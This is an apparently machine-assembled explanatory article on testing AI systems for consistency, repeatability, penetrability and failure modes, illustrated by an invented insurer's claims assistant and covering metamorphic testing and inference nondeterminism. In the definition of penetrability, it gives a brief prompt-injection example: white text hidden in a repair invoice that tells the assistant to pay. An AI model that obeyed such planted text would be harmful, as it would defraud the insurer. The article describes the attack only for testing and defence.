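# Testing AI systems for consistency, repeatability, penetrability and failure modes

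## What is being tested, and what ordinary software tests assume

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. AI systems built by machine learning are also software, but they follow rules that a training procedure derived from data, not rules that a person wrote. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, applied the older idea of a bug to these systems almost unchanged, defining it as any imperfection "that causes a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". It added that the imperfection may be in the data, the learning program or the framework underneath it.

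The running example is an invented insurer that uses a language model to handle household claims. The model receives the text of a claim and the customer's policy, and returns one of three answers: pay, reject, or refer to a person. Testers can examine four properties of this claims assistant.

- *Consistency* means giving answers that agree with one another when inputs are related in a known way. Two descriptions of the same burst pipe, in different words, should get the same answer.
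- *Repeatability* means giving the same result again, either from the same model on the same input or from a model trained again. The assistant should not pay a claim at nine o'clock and reject the identical claim at ten.
- *Penetrability* is how easily an attacker can make a system break its rules, given stated access and effort. A claimant might hide a line of white text in a repair invoice, instructing the assistant to pay.
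- A *failure mode* is a recurring way of going wrong, described by its trigger, the behaviour and the consequence. When an invoice is in dollars, the assistant treats the figure as pounds, and the insurer pays the wrong amount.

A system can have all of these properties and still be wrong. An assistant that rejected every claim would be useless, even though it would be perfectly consistent and repeatable and very hard to trick into paying.

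### Models, training and sampling

Here, a model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, a program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding in examples, measuring the error in the output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Language models are first trained at length on general data (pretraining), then trained further to shape their behaviour, including when they refuse a request (post-training). A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

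The insurer probably won't do any training itself. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model, which means writing instructions for it without changing its weights.

A language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every possible next token the model computes a score. A setting called temperature, T, governs how the scores become probabilities:

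probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Sampling draws one token at random with those probabilities. Suppose each of the assistant's answers is a single token, and for some claim the scores are 2 for pay, 1 for refer and 0 for reject. At T = 1 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one run in three gives an answer other than pay. At T = 0.5, the probability of pay rises to 87%. In theory, as T falls towards zero, the top-scoring token is drawn every time. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its API reference that even at a temperature of 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

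Testers may not be able to choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work launched in October 2026, can return an error. Cohere's *predictable outputs*, a page in its developer documentation, describes a seed setting for sampling that makes consecutive identical requests return the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed.

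An agent is a model connected to tools, which are ordinary programs the model calls by outputting their names and arguments. The surrounding code, often called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. If the claims assistant could look up policies and issue payments itself, it would be an agent.

### How engineers test ordinary software

Part of the insurer's system is ordinary code. One function calculates the payout by subtracting the excess (the part the customer bears) from the amount claimed and capping the result at the policy limit. That rule is a specification. For a claim of £1,200, an excess of £200 and a limit of £5,000, it requires an output of £1,000. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, which here is simple arithmetic.

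A unit test is code that runs one component on its own with a given input and checks the result. An integration test does the same for several components joined together. Engineers rerun all these tests after each change to the program. If a test that used to pass now fails, the change has caused a regression. Tests kept to catch regressions are called regression tests.

Coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of tests has exercised. The £1,200 claim runs the subtraction but never triggers the cap, so the tester adds a £9,000 claim to exercise that branch too. Mutation testing is a stricter check in which a tool plants small faults in the code, such as changing a minus to a plus, and counts how many the tests catch. These measures can show which parts of the program the tests have missed, but even a perfect score does not prove the program correct. In a penetration test, someone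 attacks the running system as an intruder would, perhaps by altering the claim number in a web address to see whether another customer's file opens.

### Five assumptions

These methods depend on five assumptions that are so safe for most programs that engineers rarely state them, but the claims assistant violates them all. The assumptions are that someone has written down the correct behaviour, that the same input gives the same output, that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, that the code that runs shows the program's logic, and that a repair in one place doesn't change behaviour elsewhere.

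Ordinary software tests assume that the correct behaviour is written down. Nobody can write rules that identify genuine, covered claims from their wording; if the insurer could, it would have little need for a model. Engineers build ordinary code deductively from rules, whereas training infers the logic from data (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022, *Software Testing for Machine Learning*). The insurer has a file of past claims and its staff's decisions, and this data becomes the oracle, the standard for judging the model's output. The data may misrepresent the problem, a difficulty that Seca (2021) treats as central in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*. If staff wrongly paid one past claim in twenty, a model that matches the file perfectly has learned to pay claims that should be rejected.

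Free text is even harder to test. If the assistant also drafts a letter to the customer, many different letters would be acceptable, so the tester learns little by comparing the draft with one expected text. Teams often have to decide what "good" means before they can test for it. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of practitioners who evaluate products built on large language models (LLMs), fourteen participants described deriving their criteria from qualitative material, usually starting from concepts that some of them called "fluffy". Testers can avoid part of the problem by using metamorphic relations, which are rules for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way.

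*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary programs sometimes vary from run to run, such as when parallel processes finish in a different order, but engineers can usually control this. The assistant varies by design. A claim that scores 67% for "pay" will fail a test expecting "pay" about one time in three, even though nothing has changed. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of a bug. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) made the same point about earlier systems, which developers judged by overall accuracy. But an overall score can hide severe failures in one kind of case. *CASPER* (2026), following an earlier case study of toxicity detection, settles on the slice, a group of related cases (such as all water-damage claims under £1,000) on which the model ought to do uniformly well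 or uniformly badly.

The model can also change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) describes providers updating hosted models without changing the version. After such an update, the insurer's test sends the same input to what is in effect a different program.

When the payout function handles £1,200 correctly, a tester can reasonably infer that it handles £1,201. Ordinary code can also change behaviour abruptly, but the specification defines where (here, at the policy limit), and testers put cases on both sides. A learned model changes behaviour abruptly at points nobody chose. Marijan and Gotlieb cite a 2017 experiment in which adversarial sentences, inserted into a reading-comprehension test, cut a system's score from 75% to 36%. Today's models read much better, so those figures are out of date, but Ma and colleagues still list this sensitivity among the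 basic differences from conventional software. If a claimant adds that her brother-in-law is a plumber, the model's decision might change from "pay" to "refer", and tests of the original wording would not reveal this. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence about similar inputs than it would be in ordinary software. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that many similar bugs lie near a single machine-learning bug, so a failed test probably means that similar inputs will fail too.

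Code coverage is also not a meaningful measure of how thoroughly a model has been tested. If a branch of the payout function has never run, its rule is untested. The model's code contains no rule about burst pipes. It runs much the same multiplications and additions for every claim, and how it treats different claims depends on its weights. One claim of any kind can therefore execute nearly every line and leave almost every behaviour untested. Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead of lines, but that measure has its own problems. Failures are also harder to diagnose. *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, distinguishes an error (a human action), a defect (a flaw in the system) and a failure (the deviation that people observe). A programmer can normally trace a wrong payout to a faulty line, but when the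 assistant wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer can see the failure but cannot trace it to a line of code.

Fixes to ordinary code break other things often enough that programmers run regression tests, but a programmer can at least trace which other parts depend on the changed line. Suppose the assistant keeps wrongly rejecting claims for storm-damaged fences, and the insurer trains it further on fence examples. The extra training changes weights that the model also uses for every other decision, so its handling of burst pipes may change too. Rewording the prompt is no safer, because the model processes the whole prompt for every claim.

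*ReCatcher* (2025) measured such side effects in models that write Python code. Merging a coding model with a general-purpose one worsened several aspects of the code, including logical correctness, by up to 18%. GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports. Pan and colleagues found the same problem in production, where upgrades could break an agent's workflow and force a team to keep running the old model alongside the new one.

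Regression testing still works, but the comparison changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of high-value cases that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the bulk of the source documents changes. These cases check for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or weakened refusals, and do not require identical text. Because running every test after every change is expensive, *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing which tests to run, across ten agent benchmarks.

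### Tests that carry over unchanged

Most of the code in an LLM application is conventional, and conventional tests work on it. Ma and colleagues divide such an application into an outer shell of interfaces and data handling, a middle layer that assembles prompts, and the model itself. Unit, interface, integration and performance tests apply directly to the shell. In the insurer's application, the shell extracts text from a PDF, fetches the right policy, reads the answer out of the model's output and sends the payment. A tester can replace the model with a stand-in that returns fixed text, so the result is the same on every run. The tester can then feed the next component "PAY", "pay, once receipts arrive" and an empty string, and check that anything unrecognised goes to a person.

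*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Unit tests suit an agent's tools, memory and knowledge base. One sensible test checks whether a user can access another user's stored data. To test the rest of the agent, testers need traces, which are records of the steps between input and output.

Unit tests can catch mistakes in training code as well. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier for predicting match results that always reported zero error and 100% accuracy, with no error message. Its author had given the model a single output and then applied the formula above, known as softmax. With only one output, softmax always returns a probability of 1. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it was always 0 and the program had nothing to learn from. A unit test asserting that the penalty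 is never zero would have exposed the mistake.

Such tests can find many bugs. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten large open-source agent systems and isolated the harness code that depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' own tests covered 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches, and caught 34% of planted faults. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. Using their own test generator, Xiong and colleagues then found 122 real bugs in the harnesses, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared.

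### What developers test in practice

Older surveys found gaps in the testing of machine-learning software. Wang and colleagues found no unit tests in 68% of 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects, using a crude filter that checked whether any file name or path contained the word "test". Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) read the tests of eleven open-source systems by hand for *Studying the Practices of Testing Machine Learning Software in the Wild*. Engineers often checked correctness, robustness and data validity, but security and privacy made up at most 2% of the tested properties in any type of system.

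With language models, people took over much of the checking. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built LLM applications and found that manual exploration was the most common method, ahead of unplanned tinkering. A smaller number wrote unit tests for the surrounding code. Students are a weak guide to industry, but Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern among deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation, while 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. Their respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Limited tools are probably part of the reason for relying on people. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that PyTest and Unittest, two standard Python test frameworks, have no built-in way to make assertions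 about varying outputs, an agent's sequence of steps, or its side effects.

The most recent count, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), covers 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars each. It found conventional tests in 87% of them and security or safety tests in 61%, but did not assess whether the tests worked. Eight projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks, such as the white text in the repair invoice.

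## Checking consistency without an answer key

To check whether the claims assistant decided a claim correctly, a tester needs to know the correct decision, and for a new claim there usually isn't one on record. This is the oracle problem. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of it: either no procedure exists for finding the correct output, or one exists but takes too much time or money to use. The insurer mostly faces the second. An experienced claims handler could decide every test claim, but at ten minutes each, 500 claims would take about two working weeks.

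Larger test sets are harder still, but Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that real confidence often requires millions of inputs, because small changes of wording can alter a model's answer and failures can be rare. Many teams also use an off-the-shelf model because they have no labelled data for training one, which usually means they have none for testing either.

Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids the need for an answer key by comparing several outputs of the same system with each other. The standard example is a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 10°, but does know that adding a full turn leaves it unchanged. If the program returns different values for 10° and 370°, it has a bug.

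### How metamorphic testing works

The procedure has five steps.

1. *Choose source inputs.* Testers usually pick them at random. Zhou and colleagues recommend dividing the possible inputs into groups and sampling each group in proportion to its size, which they prove is never worse than random choice at finding faults. If 60% of the insurer's claims concern water damage, 300 of 500 test claims should too.
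2. *Transform each source input* into a follow-up input, for example by paraphrasing it.
3. *Run the system on both.*
4. *Compare the two outputs with the relation*, the rule for how they should be connected.
5. *Examine the violations*, because some will be false alarms.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation formally. Let f be the system and x₁, …, xₙ two or more inputs. The relation is an implication from a condition on the inputs, Rᵢ, to a condition on the outputs, Rₒ:

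Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A test fails when Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false. In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = x₁ + 360° and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁).

Some relations require the output to stay the same, while others require it to change in a stated direction. In an example from *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a program landing a spacecraft should use more thrust if gravity increases. Researchers have concentrated on the first kind. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks, and the most common requirement was an equivalent output. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of models that process program code. All 45 tested whether models withstand changes that preserve the code's behaviour, such as swapping one kind of loop for another.

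A system can do well on tests that require the same output by responding too little to changes in its input. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) gave about 200 review sentences to a small, older model that labels text positive or negative. The model kept its answer for 100% of sentences after synonym replacement, 98.5% after typing errors and 96.5% after changes of word order. But when they negated the sentences, turning "good" into "not good", it changed its answer correctly only 28.5% of the time, a weakness the other three tests did not reveal.

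### A test of 500 claims

Suppose the insurer's tester draws 500 past claims and applies three relations to each, making 1,500 pairs. The counts are invented.

| Change to the claim | Required result | Violations in 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the customer's account | Same answer | 35 |
| Replace the claimant's name | Same answer | 18 |
| Move the damage to a month after the policy ended | "Pay" must become "refer" or "reject", and no other answer may become "pay" | 22 |

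That is 75 violations, or 5%. Before trusting this figure, the tester needs to know how often the assistant gives different answers to identical inputs, which can happen because of sampling or the way servers process requests. So the tester first runs the 500 unchanged claims twice. Suppose 10 of them, or 2%, get a different answer the second time.

Even if the changes had no effect, about 2% of the 1,500 pairs (30 pairs) would still disagree. So perhaps 30 of the 75 violations are failures of repeatability, and only about 45 (3% of the pairs) are evidence of inconsistency. The two problems need different repairs, because teaching the assistant to ignore differences in wording won't stop its answers from varying on identical text.

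This subtraction is rough because it relies on only ten disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, so noise alone might produce anywhere from 16 to 55 violations. The subtraction also suits the expiry relation poorly, because only some disagreements there count as violations, and paying on an expired policy is wrong even if the assistant would do it only one time in ten.

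Subtraction also doesn't identify which violations are noise, so the tester has to rerun the violating pairs to find out. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 groups of related inputs that had violated a relation, nine times each. Counting the original run, 28% failed all ten times, 62% failed at least six times, and 8% failed only the first time.

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the assistant is sensitive to names, perhaps because it fears discrimination. A useful comparison is between changing the name and making some other edit of similar size. Repeating the unchanged claim is not enough, because any edit may change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed it in 14.1%. The two rates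 were statistically indistinguishable, so the first does not by itself show gender bias. They then revisited a published analysis that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still find real bias, and did so when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

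In the insurer's test, changing the name altered 18 answers and paraphrasing altered 35, so there is no sign of special sensitivity to names. A fair comparison would need a paraphrase that changes as few words as the name change does. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, comparing them is more sensitive than counting changed answers, because a fall in the probability of "pay" from 95% to 85% usually leaves the answer unchanged.

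### Invalid relations

A violation that recurs on every rerun can still be caused by a faulty test. Suppose the paraphrase changes "water came through the ceiling overnight" to "water had been coming through the ceiling", and the policy excludes gradual damage. The assistant is then right to change its answer, because the paraphrase changed the meaning of the claim.

Such false alarms are common. In the largest study so far, Cho and colleagues implemented 36 relations and ran about 560,000 groups of related inputs through GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, on four language tasks. On average, 18% of groups violated their relation, though the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. These models are old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The finding about false alarms is more likely to hold. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged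 62% of them genuine. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool they used, reports that the share of false alarms varies from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed too much or too little. One introduced a spelling mistake that turned "capital" into "apitpul", so nobody could be expected to understand the question. Free-text outputs also caused false alarms, because the program comparing them did not always recognise two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent. The claims assistant avoids this problem because it has only three fixed answers. Rerunning the tests does not filter out bad transformations. The false alarms they caused failed all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for genuine faults.

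Finding relations is part of the difficulty. Testers guess them, mine them from existing material or crowd-source them, according to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), which presents mathematical optimisation as a rare field where theory supplies provably valid relations. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 studies and found that language models suggest useful relations that human testers had missed, along with many that sound plausible but are wrong. They suspect that checking whether relations are valid may partly replace finding them as the bottleneck.

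Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, screen relations before running them. They test neural networks that predict fluid flow, and accept a relation only if it meets four conditions:

- it has a basis in the physics or the software;
- the transformation's preconditions hold;
- the outputs remain comparable afterwards;
- the permitted deviation is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

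A candidate relation can be kept, used only as a stress test, rejected, or deferred until there is more evidence. Renumbering the points of the simulation grid should change nothing, so that relation was kept, and the network satisfied it to machine precision. Mirroring the flow became a stress test because the symmetry was only approximate. A conservation rule was deferred because the reference data did not satisfy it exactly either. For air flowing past a wing, a rule that holds only for fluids that don't compress was rejected.

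The same screening works for insurance. The rule "changing the postcode should not change the answer" fails the precondition test wherever cover depends on flood risk. The measurement condition also rules out using single runs to enforce a 1% limit on violations after paraphrasing, because the assistant gives different answers on 2% of identical claims.

### Comparing systems, checking properties and using a judge

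Metamorphic testing is most useful when a tester doesn't know the correct answer but knows how changing the input should affect it.

Differential testing gives the same input to two independently built systems. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. It works well when a trusted alternative exists, for instance when the insurer replaces its old payout code and can run both versions side by side. It works less well with two language models, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate.

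Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. Take only the claims that the insurer ought to reject. If one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and another a share p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share that both wrongly accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of bad claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of the bad claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%, so the weaker model misses half of the better model's mistakes. Using a second model from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell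 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

Property-based testing generates many inputs and looks for any output that breaks a rule every output must satisfy. It began with QuickCheck, a tool from 2000. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) lists typical properties, such as that decoding an encoded message returns the original, and counts metamorphic relations as another kind of property. Property-based testing is the best choice when the output has a definite structure. The checks take little enough computation to run on every live claim as well as in tests.

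In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) apply three such checks to data that a model extracts from invoices and receipts. The output must have the right format, each value must appear in the document, and the totals must add up to within 0.5%. These checks can raise false alarms. In two datasets that the researchers had corrected by hand, 3.5% and 4.5% of documents failed at least one check, mostly because of confusion between commas and decimal points, but sometimes because the shop had made an arithmetic error.

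The properties also need a source other than the program under test, because if the code applies a wrong rule consistently, every test derived from that code will pass. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write property tests for 25 applications built by other agents. One version of the method derived properties from the code, and the other started from the requirements document. Together they found 169 probable bugs. Both versions found 70 of these, while 56 were found only with the requirements and 43 only from the code.

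Neither method can say whether a letter to a customer is clear and polite. For qualities like these, teams use a second model as judge, and the judge makes errors of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes them with two numbers: sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good letters but also 30% of bad ones. If half the letters are good, the judge approves 45% + 15% = 60% of them. The insurer can correct for this:

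true share = (approved share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. This method still needs a small answer key, because people have to label a sample of letters to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two assistants is riskier than scoring one, because the correction may not hold equally well for both.

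Adding more AI judges to a panel helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ). The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and the best member beat the panel on two other datasets. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

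### Consistent and wrong

The assistant that rejects every claim would pass all 1,500 of the insurer's pairs, since its answer never changes and it never approves a claim on an expired policy. The main weakness of metamorphic testing is that a system can satisfy every relation and still be wrong throughout. Adding a relation that requires the answer to change would expose this assistant, but not one that applied the same wrong interpretation of an exclusion to every claim.

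Cho and colleagues could measure the weakness because their datasets included correct answers. The model answered the source input incorrectly in about 37% of groups, and the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those. A model that misreads a text often misreads its paraphrase in the same way.

A model's agreement with itself is no better a guide to whether its answers are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), students on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On difficult multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Newer models will make fewer errors, but getting the same answer repeatedly will still not be evidence that it is true.

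Contradictions are more informative, but they don't reveal every error. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which a tester can see without an answer key. But a model that accepts only the second is consistent and wrong, and without the key its answers look like correct ones. In the models' written answers, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted.

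Defenders of metamorphic testing don't dispute any of this. Relations are necessary conditions for correctness, as Gross and colleagues state formally, but not sufficient ones. Violating a valid relation therefore shows that something is wrong, but outputs that satisfy it can still be incorrect. The case for using relations is that they find faults with little effort, since a tester can write one once and apply it to any number of unlabelled inputs. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and watch for a rise in the failure rate. Relations also catch faults that an answer key misses. In about 11% of the groups that Cho and colleagues ran, the source answer was correct but the relation failed, probably because the model got the follow-up wrong.

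The full check takes the insurer 2,500 model runs, after which a claims handler examines 75 pairs instead of deciding 500 claims. The insurer still needs some correct answers to catch consistent errors, but not many. If the assistant is consistently wrong on 5% of claims, a random sample of 100 claims that experts have decided will include at least one of those errors more than 99% of the time.

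## Getting the same output twice from the same model

In the insurer's test, 10 of 500 claims got a different answer when the tester ran them again. Sampling is a likely cause. Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling, but some answers will probably still change. The remaining variation comes from the arithmetic that produces the scores.

### From rounding to a different answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, has a short demonstration:

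(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Adding 0.1 to it makes no difference at that precision, so the 0.1 is lost if the program adds before it subtracts. Less extreme numbers can lose digits too. With three digits of precision, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4.

A model scores each token by adding up long lists of numbers, and its output can vary with the order of addition. That order changes because the server is handling other people's requests too. A popular explanation was that the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong. It multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

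Servers process requests in batches to make full use of the hardware, and the batch grows when more users are active. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, explain this with a kernel that adds up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row arrives alone, the kernel splits it between two parts of the chip and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, there is enough work for each part to take whole rows, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the numbers are 1e20, 0.1, -1e20 and 0.1. The split sum comes to 0 and the unsplit sum to 0.1. (The exact answer is 0.2.)

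Batch invariance means that a request gets the same numerical result whichever other requests the server processes with it. Standard servers lack it, so scores can vary with batch size. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that scores can also change when a server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same opening. The insurer's prompts probably all open with the same instructions, so this reuse is likely to affect them.

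The changes are tiny, and they alter the output only when two tokens are almost tied. *BLOCKLOCK* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small open model answering an exam question. At the 280th step, one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead, and from then on the model was continuing a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured in *LLM-42* how quickly texts diverge after such a change. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again under load, producing 512 tokens for each. The two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no consecutive tokens matched after it.

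The flip that Qi and colleagues caught occurred when the request was the only one in its batch. The default kernel for one operation gave different results on repeated runs. This is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's explanation, in which each kernel is repeatable and only the batch varies.

### One thousand requests, eighty outputs

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

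Both birthplaces are correct, so that change did no harm. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often the final answer changes. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, again at temperature 0. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%). With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points for each model, so a tester who looked only at the total score would have missed the changes. Qi and colleagues found a similar rate in a function-calling task, where changing the rest of the batch altered the call in 2 of 188 cases.

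If the claims assistant outputs its answer as a single token, the answer can change between runs only for claims on which two answers are nearly tied. If it writes out its reasoning first, a change in any of several hundred tokens could lead it to a different answer.

### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To sum 1,000 items, a standard kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and not split them at all when it is busy. Thinking Machines Lab's version always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232. This is somewhat slower, because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch size.

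Two widely used open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer repeatable output as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version, which an operator switches on when starting the server. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labelled its version as beta in November 2026. Both options slow down every request, including those that don't need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once on SGLang and found that turning on deterministic mode because one of them needed repeatable output cut the total output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

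Their own system, LLM-42, checks output after generating it. It generates tokens at full speed as usual, then recomputes a block of them in a batch of fixed size. If the two versions match, it releases the block. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token at that point, and resumes from there. It checks only requests marked as needing repeatability. Even when every request was marked, recomputed tokens made up at most 11% of the total in tests where all requests were queued at the start, and typically over 6% where requests arrived over time.

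A third approach keeps the standard kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in a batch that is always padded to 256 places. BlockLock processes prompts together but puts each in a fixed-width row of a fixed-size batch, so changing the other prompts does not change the order of addition.

Detent, from November 2026, observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Outputs can still vary because the server chooses between kernels, and sets their options, according to the current batch. Detent finds the few values that influence this choice and fixes them in advance at settings tuned to the expected traffic.

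The costs below come from each system's own developers, who measured different things.

| System | Reported cost | What they measured, against the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 62% more time | Total time for 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens (42 seconds against 26) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time | Total time for 256 requests, averaged over three lengths and two kernel libraries |
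| LLM-42 | 2% fewer tokens per second | Eleven requests at once, one of which must be repeatable |
| CoRun | 68% more time | One generation step for 32 requests |
| BlockLock | 5% to 7% more time | Groups of four requests with 64 output tokens each |
| Detent | 4% to 17% more time per token | Several workloads on four GPUs, tuned for each load |

Estimates of how much deterministic mode slows the same system vary widely with the load, so these figures do not rank the systems. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, and Gond and colleagues found that it produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Xin and colleagues found that it took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as standard mode, compared with 2.8 to 10.3 times for vLLM's deterministic mode. Some of their tests ran close to the standard server's maximum load, where a slower server cannot keep up and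 requests queue.

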